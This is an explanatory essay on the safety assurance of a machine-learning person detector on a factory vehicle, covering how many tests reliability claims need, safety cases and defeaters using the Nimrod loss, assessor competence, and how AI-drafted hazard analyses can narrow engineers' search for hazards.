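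Finally, somebody has to recognise every failure. If the person who reviews the recordings notices only half the misses, a clean record supports a limit twice as high as the one the formula gives. Failures can be hard to judge even from good recordings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that brakes a car. The absence of a collision afterwards does not show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The paper's calculations assume that this reconstruction is correct.

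### The detector alone and with the scanner

In the current design, conventional equipment prevents collisions whatever the network outputs. Suppose the accountable manager asks what it would take to count the detector as part of that protection. The target, again invented, is at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The vehicle has two encounters per hour.

If the detector were the only protection, 2 × p could be at most 10⁻⁶, so p could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one miss in two million encounters. The team would need 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 6 million tests without a failure. At two encounters per hour, that is 3 million hours of driving. Running day and night, one vehicle would take about 340 years, and a fleet of fifty would take almost seven.

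If the scanner can also stop the vehicle, a dangerous event requires both to fail. Let s be the probability that the scanner fails in an encounter that the detector has missed:

dangerous events per hour = 2 × p × s

If s is at most 1 in 10,000, p can be as high as 10⁻⁶ / (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻³, or one miss in 200 encounters. Showing that p is no higher than this would take about 600 tests, which the team could stage in a few weeks.

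In this calculation, the scanner provides most of the protection. If the detector missed 20% of encounters, as the earlier requirement for gentle slowing allowed, the scanner could fail in at most 1 in 400,000 of them.

### When one obstruction defeats both

The value of s is easy to get wrong because it applies only to encounters that the detector misses. It is not the scanner's failure rate over all encounters.

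Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000, a stack of pallets hides the person from both the camera and the scanner until it is too late to stop. These encounters alone produce 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 dangerous events per hour, which is 2,000 times the target. If the detector misses 5 encounters in 1,000, including this one, the scanner also fails for one in five of those misses, rather than one in 10,000. The 600 tests might not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 600 encounters has a 55% chance of containing no such obstruction.

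Testing cannot easily establish s either. By the same formula, to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 encounters in which the detector misses the person and the scanner does not fail. If the detector misses the person in one encounter in 200, collecting 30,000 misses takes six million encounters, as many as for the detector alone. The team could switch the detector off and test the scanner 30,000 times, but those tests would mostly cover encounters in which the detector would have found the person. The evidence for s therefore has to come mainly from features of the design, such as measured sight lines, railings and a rule about where pallets may stand.

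Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found the same difficulty with programs that separate teams write for the same task. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that such programs fail independently at very high reliability, and that other arguments are too weak to take this as an axiom. A scanner and a camera differ more than two programs do, but they can still fail together, for example when a stack of pallets blocks both. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using different designs improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

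### Why benchmark accuracy does not supply p

A detector's published accuracy can't be used directly as the value of 1 − p, because it depends on the mix of inputs in the test sample. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Both testers calculated accuracy correctly, but neither sample had the customer's mix of animals.

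A benchmark for person detectors has the same defect, since its mix of postures and lighting differs from the factory's. Its results are also measured per image, while p applies to encounters. Its score may combine missed people with harmless false alarms. Even a perfect result on 5,000 independent images would only support the claim that the miss rate is at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 1,200 times the rate the detector would need to achieve if it worked alone.

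Tests that concentrate on difficult situations are good for finding faults, but they do not provide p either. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a failing input proves that failure is possible but does not show whether the failure rate is acceptable. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could correct many such faults and hardly change the risk.

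### Weighting results by how often conditions occur

The detector's own test set has as many kneeling people as walking people, because the team wanted to measure both well. Its plain average therefore describes no real factory. To estimate p, the team has to multiply the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of encounters at work, and add the results. In this invented example, the miss rates are treated as exactly known:

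| Condition | Share of test set | Share of encounters at work | Miss rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, day | 25% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Upright, night | 25% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| Kneeling, day | 25% | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Kneeling, night | 25% | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |

The unweighted average over the test set is 3.1%, but the weighted estimate of p is 0.35%, which is within the 0.5% that the detector is allowed to miss when the scanner supports it.

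That conclusion depends heavily on the smallest share. Suppose people kneeling at night actually account for 3% of encounters, and upright people by day for 68%. Then p is 0.55% and the claim is false, even though the network is the same. The shares could also change later, for example if the factory moves its packing work to the night shift.

The team could estimate the shares from a month of recordings, but a person should count the encounters. If the team counted them from the detector's log, a condition in which the detector misses half the people would get about half its proper weight. If nobody can defend the shares, the safe course is to use the worst miss rate, here 10%.

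Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this weighting on a much finer scale. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from operating data how often an input falls into each cell.
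3. Test many slightly different inputs in each cell to estimate its failure rate.
4. Multiply, add up, and carry the uncertainty of the estimates through to an upper limit.

In one demonstration, a network had to sort points in a square into two classes. With 62,500 cells of equal weight, the estimated failure rate was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by use raised the estimate to 0.49%, because inputs were most frequent near the border between the classes, where the network made most of its errors.

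Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (eight for an underwater robot's camera) and test only a sample of cells. One of their seven listed assumptions is that the data represent real use, which they admit may not hold because developers often collect balanced data.

Dong and colleagues' treatment of cells with no labelled data is more worrying for the vehicle, because it takes the network's own majority answer there as correct. If the detector consistently overlooks people kneeling behind a certain kind of pallet, the method could record "nobody there" as correct and count the misses as successes. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest paying people to label such regions. Treating the network's answers as correct may also help explain why, on one sparse dataset, their estimate was 0.8% when the ordinary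 test error was 8%. If the test points were a fair sample of use, the ordinary error would also estimate the failure rate, so an assessor should ask why the two figures differ tenfold.

Wiesbrock divides the operating domain into conditions that people can name, such as weather and type of track for a driverless train. The division should continue until the failure rate is about the same throughout each condition. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model of use is better than none. A rough model does help in estimating p, but it is a poor basis for a claim that only just meets its target. The National Academies add that a team cannot check before deployment whether the novel situations in its tests represent those the system will meet.

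### Random or systematic failure

Even if the team had a defensible value for p, it would still have to decide where that value belongs in a safety argument. Braband and Schäbe treat a network's errors as random failures, so they would count p toward the same failure limit as worn-out hardware. In their example, a SIL 1 function that operates only on demand may fail in up to one demand in ten. They split this 0.1 equally between hardware and the AI. Of the AI's 0.05, half covers wrong classifications, calculated with pessimistic values for what the model has learned from its data. The other half covers the chance that the true values are even worse.

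Setting aside a share of the budget for limited data is a good idea, but dividing the budget increases the number of tests needed. If the vehicle's hardware used half of the 10⁻⁶ per hour, the number of tests would double to 12 million for the detector alone, or to 1,200 for the detector with the scanner.

Braband and Schäbe also consider relying on failure-free operation, and ask for 3 million hours of it for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure uses the strict end of its band, but the SIL 4 figure uses the lenient end. At the strict end, SIL 4 would need 3 billion hours.

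One objection is that a network's misses are systematic rather than random. A fixed network that misses a person in one image will miss that person every time it processes the same image, in every vehicle that uses the network. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures through development methods rather than failure rates.

A deterministic component can still have a failure rate in use. The network's output for each image is fixed, but the images it receives depend on where people happen to walk and kneel. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of the standard recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4, while Part 7 recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Ladkin calls the statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial.

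Braband and Schäbe are right that the misses have a rate and that the budget should include it. But misses can share a cause in a way that hardware failures usually don't. A worn relay in one vehicle is little evidence of wear in the other 49, whereas new lamps could make the detector worse in all fifty on the same night. The detector may also miss the same worker every day if that worker always kneels at the same machine. So besides including the rate in the budget, the team should state the conditions in which it holds and still apply every available measure against systematic failure.

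Calculating a software failure rate can be worthwhile even when no standard requires it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that the calculation helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Standards are unlikely to require it because it is not practical for all software, so a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

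### The limits of testing and what came later

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that the usual statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and correct faults did not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined the same limits in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour prompted that work. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, 3/p is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

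Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, made the corresponding argument about self-driving cars. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse. Zhao and colleagues put the required distance at millions or billions of miles and say that the industry therefore prefers to test selected high-risk scenarios. They object that testers who cover many scenarios still can't tell how much risk remains unless they know how often each scenario occurs.

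Counting other evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad extend, the assessor starts with a limited statement of belief that they can defend, then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits it.

Suppose that evidence from development justifies 90% confidence that the detector misses at most one encounter in 2,000, ten times better than the required one in 200. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that it meets the requirement is at least:

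(0.9 × 0.9995ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9995ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)

If the team starts out 90% confident of a tenfold margin, it reaches 95% confidence after 166 tests, compared with about 600 under the simple formula. If it starts out only 50% confident, it needs about 650. For a detector that works alone, starting at 90% reduces the number of tests from six million to 1.7 million, which is still more than the factory can run.

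A single failure can undo much of this. Salako and Muhammad distinguish false alarms from misses and compare assessors with different information. In one of their cases, an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred needed about a thousandth as many further tests to recover 95% confidence as an assessor who knew its type. The less detailed record made the software look better than the evidence justified. In another case, the assessor could not rule out that one type of error never happened, and no number of further passes restored any confidence. The vehicle's team should therefore record the type of each failure, not just that a test failed.

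Salako and Muhammad also calculate how confidence changes when the tests may not be independent. It rises with each pass at first, but after a very long run without failures it begins to fall, because unusually easy conditions become a plausible explanation for the success. More passes in the same aisle cannot rule out that explanation, so the team would have to vary the conditions.

They also describe introducing a system in stages, so that early use puts few people at risk while evidence accumulates. The factory could log the detector's outputs for months while keeping the speed limits in force.

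All these savings depend on the initial belief. Experts form it by weighing factors such as test results, the development process and the developers' competence. The vehicle's engineers downloaded their detector and have little evidence about its makers, so they would struggle to defend 90% confidence and should plan for at least 600 tests.

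## How safety arguments are checked, and how AI assistance affects the checking

Suppose the vehicle's team stages 600 encounters, sees no failures and puts the result in the safety case. An assessor then has to judge whether those tests support the claim, and whether the claims together cover everything that could hurt someone, because a safety argument can look complete even when it fails on one or both of these points.

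### Faults in a finished argument

A missing hazard is hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify its systems against their safety requirements. Engineers made the mistakes earlier, when they decided what those requirements should be. For example, they had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

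Someone might load the factory vehicle with a pipe that sticks out a metre to one side. If nobody on the team thought of this, the argument will contain no claim about it, and an assessor could confirm every claim in the argument without discovering the danger.

Another fault is evidence that does not bear on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from the useful conclusion someone draws from it, and expect a justification for the step between them. They also ask how much the evidence should change anyone's mind. One measure they give compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

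weight of evidence = ln [P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)]

Suppose the vehicle has run for three months without a collision. The scanner and railings prevent collisions whatever the detector does, so this record might have a probability of 99.9% with a good detector and 99.8% with a useless one. The weight is about 0.001, so the record is almost no evidence of whether the detector is good. Passing 600 independent tests is much stronger evidence. A detector that misses one encounter in 2,000 has a 74% chance of passing them all, while one that misses one in 200 has a 5% chance, so the weight is about 2.7.

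People are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this bias, together with complacency, the main hazard in assurance work. For example, a team that believes in its detector may stage many more easy approaches than ones designed to defeat it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports the findings of the independent inquiry that followed. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the most likely cause as fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

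The aircraft had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third. The safety case listed the fatal hazard as H73, but BAE had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The MOD team later rated H73 "Tolerable". Staff from the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

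The safety case had a list of hazards, an independent adviser and the necessary signatures, but the people responsible had not done the work these were supposed to represent. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was poor evidence about the risk of this fire, because BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and a duct of the same kind had burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

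Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The equivalent in the factory would be an argument about kneeling workers written by people who had never asked the shift supervisor where workers kneel.

The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That conclusion was easier to reach because the inquiry's members knew which hazard to look for. But finding the hazard did not require unusual foresight, since someone had already written it down and an assessor who read the reports could have counted the open entries.

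It is hard to know how typical the Nimrod safety case was. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common shortcomings of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and audits of process rather than substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints. But accident inquiries give a poor estimate of how often safety cases are faulty.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the reasons for doubting publicly available safety cases into types. The taxonomy helps reviewers decide what to look for, but it does not show how common faults are. Lee and colleagues counted omissions, such as undefined baselines, but in published studies rather than in the safety cases that companies use to approve products.

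### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. If they had to show that it is unsafe, they would look for different evidence and interpret the same evidence differently. Leveson also finds little evidence that safety cases work, and would rather engineers analysed hazards from the start of the design than assembled an argument at the end.

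Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that published data, such as those from the North Sea, do not support one of Leveson's statements about safety cases in offshore oil and gas. Wilkinson also thinks Leveson gives too much attention to the Nimrod. Leveson's paper has useful reminders of the limitations of safety cases, Wilkinson thinks, but does not show that safety cases fail and may not have been meant to.

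At least some supporters of safety cases agree with Leveson that evidence for the practice is lacking. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* observes that researchers have worked a great deal on how to structure, review and generate safety cases, but very little on whether the practice as a whole improves safety. It proposes writing down every benefit that supporters claim and testing each one.

Haddon-Cave, whose inquiry found serious failings in the Nimrod safety case, still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. It also recommended that the operator's organisation write them, with a major role for front-line staff.

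Leveson's point about bias seems right, but it is not a reason to abandon written arguments. Without one, the vehicle's assessor would have to guess why the team thinks its 600 tests are relevant. A better response is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the argument.

### Two defeaters for the vehicle's detector

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how a team can record and resolve one:

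1. Someone attaches a doubt to a part of the argument. It can be as vague as "there's something missing here".
2. The affected claim becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top.
3. The team dismisses the doubt as unwarranted or sharpens it into a defeater and investigates.
4. If the evidence refutes the defeater, the original claim stands. If the evidence sustains it, the team must change the argument or the system, or openly accept a small remaining risk.
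5. The record stays in the file for the next person who has the same doubt.

Their example is a newly installed light. The argument is that the bulb, switch and wiring all work, and nothing else needs checking. A defeater is that the bulb may soon wear out, so working now is not enough. The original evidence was all true, but the claim should have covered whether the light will keep working.

An example claim about the vehicle is that the detector finds people in time on at least 80% of approaches during the day shift. That rate would be good enough for the detector's role of preventing hard stops. The results below are invented.

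The first defeater is that everyone in the staged approaches wore an orange vest. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls this kind of defeater "undercutting". The test results may be correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because the network may be detecting vests rather than people. The team stages another 100 approaches with different people in grey coats, and the detector finds 90 of them in time. A detector with a true rate of 80% would find 90 or more less than 1% of the time, so the team can reasonably treat the defeater as refuted until the network changes.

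The second defeater is that the testers cleaned the lens every morning, whereas maintenance staff clean it once a week. This defeater is "rebutting" because it gives a reason to think the claim itself is false. With a week's dust on the lens, the detector finds only 71 of 100 people in time, which sustains the defeater. Rewording the claim to cover only clean lenses would make it true, but the detector would still miss people when the lens is dusty.

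The team adds a check that stops the vehicle from starting a shift with a dirty lens. The team then repeats the test with one shift's dust on the lens, and the detector finds 89 of 100. A burst bag of powder could still cover the lens mid-shift. The team accepts that risk in writing, because the scanner would still stop the vehicle and the dirty lens would result in a few more hard stops.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is not complete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A team can easily satisfy this rule by raising only weak defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the rationale, assumptions and potential impact of each defeater. The reasons for dismissing a defeater are the most important to record, because a reviewer can then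 check them.

Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave it to a separate document. Hazards can therefore still be missed, because the method relies on someone to think of them, such as a dusty lens.

Bloomfield and colleagues define doubt as one minus confidence and, by default, add up the doubts in all the claims that a conclusion needs, so small doubts accumulate quickly. The argument for the downloaded detector has five supporting claims. If the assessor is 95% confident in each, the total doubt is 5 × 5% = 25%, and confidence in the conclusion may be only 75%. Bloomfield and colleagues use such figures to decide where more work is needed rather than to pass or fail a case, which is sensible because the 95% is itself a judgement.

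### What an independent assessor must be competent in

The IET publishes the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013). An independent safety assessor judges, separately from the people who design, build and operate a system, whether its safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. The framework covers technical skills, behaviour and knowledge. It does not mention AI, so the last column below is a suggestion for the vehicle:

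| Area | What the framework expects | What an assessor of the detector also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | Hazard and risk analysis, auditing, and assessing safety cases | Finding overlaps or omissions in test data, and working out how many tests a claim needs |
| Behaviour | Sound judgement, integrity, interviewing, and recognising threats to independence | Refusing to accept an impressive score for a claim it does not support |
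| Knowledge | The application, its technology, the law, the standards and human factors | How trained networks fail, what retraining can change, and which AI standards are still drafts |

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows why behaviour belongs on this list. Its staff may have had the necessary knowledge, but they did not read the reports or ask intelligent questions. The ISA Working Group also tells assessors not to overstate their competence, so a machinery assessor who has never examined a test set should say so before accepting the job.

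The members of a team can supply these skills between them, but the framework expects a written justification that the team's competence matches the system, and a more rigorous check for novel designs such as the vehicle's. The buyer must also be able to judge the assessor, or get help from somebody who can. A small manufacturer could easily hire an assessor with an excellent record in railway signalling and not realise which skills the assessor lacked.

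The manufacturer could test candidate assessors by planting faults in a copy of the safety case. Suppose an assessor finds 7 of 10 planted faults and 14 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the case had about 20 real faults (14 / 0.7), about 6 of which the assessor missed. Real faults are probably harder to find, so 6 is likely too low. A missing hazard will be the hardest kind of fault to plant realistically.

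### The quality of AI-drafted analyses

A team could now ask a language model to list the vehicle's hazards, fill in the tables and write the argument. Siddique reports, in the paper on safety competence discussed earlier, that some vendors and consultants claim AI reduces certification effort by 60% to 80%. An assessor cannot judge the quality of the analysis from the effort saved.

Siddique collects several measurements of quality. They use different methods and different definitions of a good answer, so they do not form a trend:

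| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber, 2023 | Answers to hazard analysis questions | 64% contained useful information |
| Charalampidou and colleagues, 2024 | Unsafe control actions proposed by ChatGPT-4 | About half needed correction by an expert |
| Qi and colleagues, 2025 | Four models on a method that asks how a process could deviate from its design | 19% to 37% of scenarios were valid |

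Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with much stronger ones, so nobody should use these percentages to predict how a late-2026 model will perform. The newest result Siddique cites, from *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), is that performance varied significantly between hazard categories. This variation matters more to the vehicle's team than an average would, because a tool could be excellent on battery fires and poor on the habits of people who work around vehicles.

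A better model may also leave the team without the knowledge it needs. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that hazard analysis is valuable for what engineers learn while doing it, and that the resulting list is a by-product that doesn't show how much they learned. On the vehicle project, an engineer who walks the route to look for hazards may notice that people take a shortcut behind the racks. If a model produces the same list instead, the engineer may never find out about the shortcut.

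This objection has limits, because a model that finds the hazard of the protruding pipe has helped even if the engineer learned less. Many people have also filled in hazard tables by hand without learning much, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

### Siddique's model of AI assistance

Siddique uses a theoretical model to try to work out when AI assistance makes an analysis worse. The model's values are Siddique's illustrative estimates, not measurements from safety engineering.

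Siddique divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions. Domain knowledge covers how the system and its parts work. Standards expertise covers the rules and approval procedures. Operational experience comes from seeing how equipment fails in practice. Contextual understanding means recognising that the same failure can be trivial in one place and deadly in another. Judgement is the ability to estimate risk, which people develop by comparing their predictions with what happened. Siddique thinks language models are strongest on standards and weakest on the last three.

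The worry is that an engineer who reads an AI draft first will stop looking where the draft stops. Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What happens to the engineer | Estimated share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks within the categories of the draft | 0.8 |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the draft and little on looking for omissions | 0.3 |
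| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some hazards that the AI did not mention | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Gets less time, because the manager saw the AI finish in minutes | 0.6 |

On the vehicle project, an AI tool's draft might sort the hazards into collisions, falling loads and electrical faults. The engineer may check all three sections carefully and still not think of workers' growing habit of stepping out in front of a vehicle that always slows for them, because it fits none of these categories. An engineer who does think of it may wonder why a tool that draws on so much information left it out.

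There is evidence from other kinds of work that people defer to automated advice. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But the consultants were not analysing hazards, and the experiment, published in 2023, used an older model.

Siddique then compares four ways of working and estimates the share of hazards each would find. Siddique assumes that an engineer alone would find 85% and the AI alone 65%.

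| Way of working | Who does what | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then someone combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | Engineers do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer finishes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

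### The formulas for two ways of working

Let h be the chance that an engineer alone finds a given hazard, and a the chance that the AI does. When one engineer reviews an AI draft, the hazards found are those in the draft plus any others that the engineer still manages to find:

share found = a + (1 − a) × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × h

With h = 0.85 and a = 0.65, this gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68. The effects of the four mechanisms multiply, so an engineer who would normally find 85% of hazards finds fewer than 9% of those the AI missed.

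When the engineer goes first, the AI can only add to the engineer's list:

share found = h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a

One factor of 0.7 is the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts. The other is the share of the AI's ability that remains after it has seen the engineer's list, which may narrow its search too. Their product is 0.49, so the share of hazards found is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.49 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90. If the vehicle had 40 hazards, an engineer who reviewed a draft would find about 27 of them, and one who started with their own analysis would find about 36.

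The difference depends heavily on how much time the engineer has. The first formula assumes only 60% of the normal time, while the second assumes no time pressure, although Siddique says such pressure applies there too. If the engineer's ability falls to 60% in both cases, the engineer finds 67% of the hazards by going first and 68% by reviewing a draft. A manager who adopts the recommended order but also shortens the schedule could lose the whole benefit.

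Siddique writes that the same tool helps or harms depending entirely on how people use it, but in the paper's formulas the effect also depends on the AI's ability. If the AI finds 90% of hazards, a team that reviews its draft finds 91% and a team that goes first finds 92%. With these values, the paper's formula puts the level at which a draft stops doing harm at 84%, not the 74% Siddique gives. The vehicle's team cannot look up the percentage its own tool finds, because that would require a complete list of the vehicle's hazards.

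The comparison with independent analysis is also uneven, because the independent analysis used three engineers while the draft-first figure of 68% is for one reviewer. With three reviewers, the draft-first figure rises to 73%.

Siddique acknowledges that the values need to be measured and calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work in each of the four ways. Until someone runs them, the percentages should not appear in a safety case. The advice to let the engineer go first is still reasonable, because it takes little more work than the normal analysis and leaves a record of what the engineer thought of alone.

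An AI can also look for weaknesses in a finished argument. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested language models on this task in two case studies, and *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) described practical experience with it. A useless suggestion wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, whereas a good one may reveal a real problem, such as a dusty lens. The danger is that the team will treat the AI's list of weaknesses as complete.

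### AI tools in the draft standards

A draft amendment to EN 50716, the European railway software standard, would add guidance on AI tools but no new technical requirements. The April 2026 draft, published in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, explains that the standard's table of techniques for software architecture does not directly apply to support tools. The table's low grade for AI is therefore no reason to reject an AI tool that drafts documents or suggests tests. The amendment is due to be published in April 2027.

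Its most useful advice is to record the versions of any models and data that a tool depends on, and to consider keeping local copies. Otherwise, nobody may be able to reproduce an analysis after the supplier updates the model. A hazard list also has to be complete, and reproducing it would not reveal missing hazards.

The draft also notes that AI can be part of tools in any of the standard's three classes, T1 to T3. These classes depend mainly on how a tool's errors could reach the finished software or hide faults in it. Under such a scheme, a tool that only drafts hazard lists could fall into the least demanding class because it produces no code. But a hazard missing from the list may never become a requirement, and then no later test will check for it.

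The functional safety specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 has a draft annex on AI-based software tools. Siddique criticises the annex for treating a tool's output as either correct or incorrect and asking whether people can catch the errors. If a tool produces a plausible but incomplete list, there is no incorrect entry to catch. Siddique would prefer organisations to qualify the whole way of working rather than the tool alone.

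### Checking an analysis that AI helped to write

An assessor may receive two identical hazard tables, one written by engineers who spent weeks on the factory floor and one drafted by an AI and tidied up by an engineer. Siddique suggests asking which way of working the team used for each analysis, whether there is evidence that the AI was good enough for it, and where each entry came from.

The team can make these questions easy to answer by keeping dated versions. Suppose the engineer's list has 31 hazards, the AI suggests 9 more, and the team accepts 5 and records why it rejected the other 4. The assessor can see which hazards people identified and can question the rejections. If all 36 hazards first appear in the AI's draft and later edits change only the wording, the assessor should treat the list as the AI's work and look for omissions independently.

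Records can be incomplete or tidied up afterwards, so the assessor should also talk to the engineer. On the factory floor, the assessor might point to a doorway and ask what could go wrong if the racks beside it moved two metres closer. An engineer who did the analysis should be able to start answering without opening the table.
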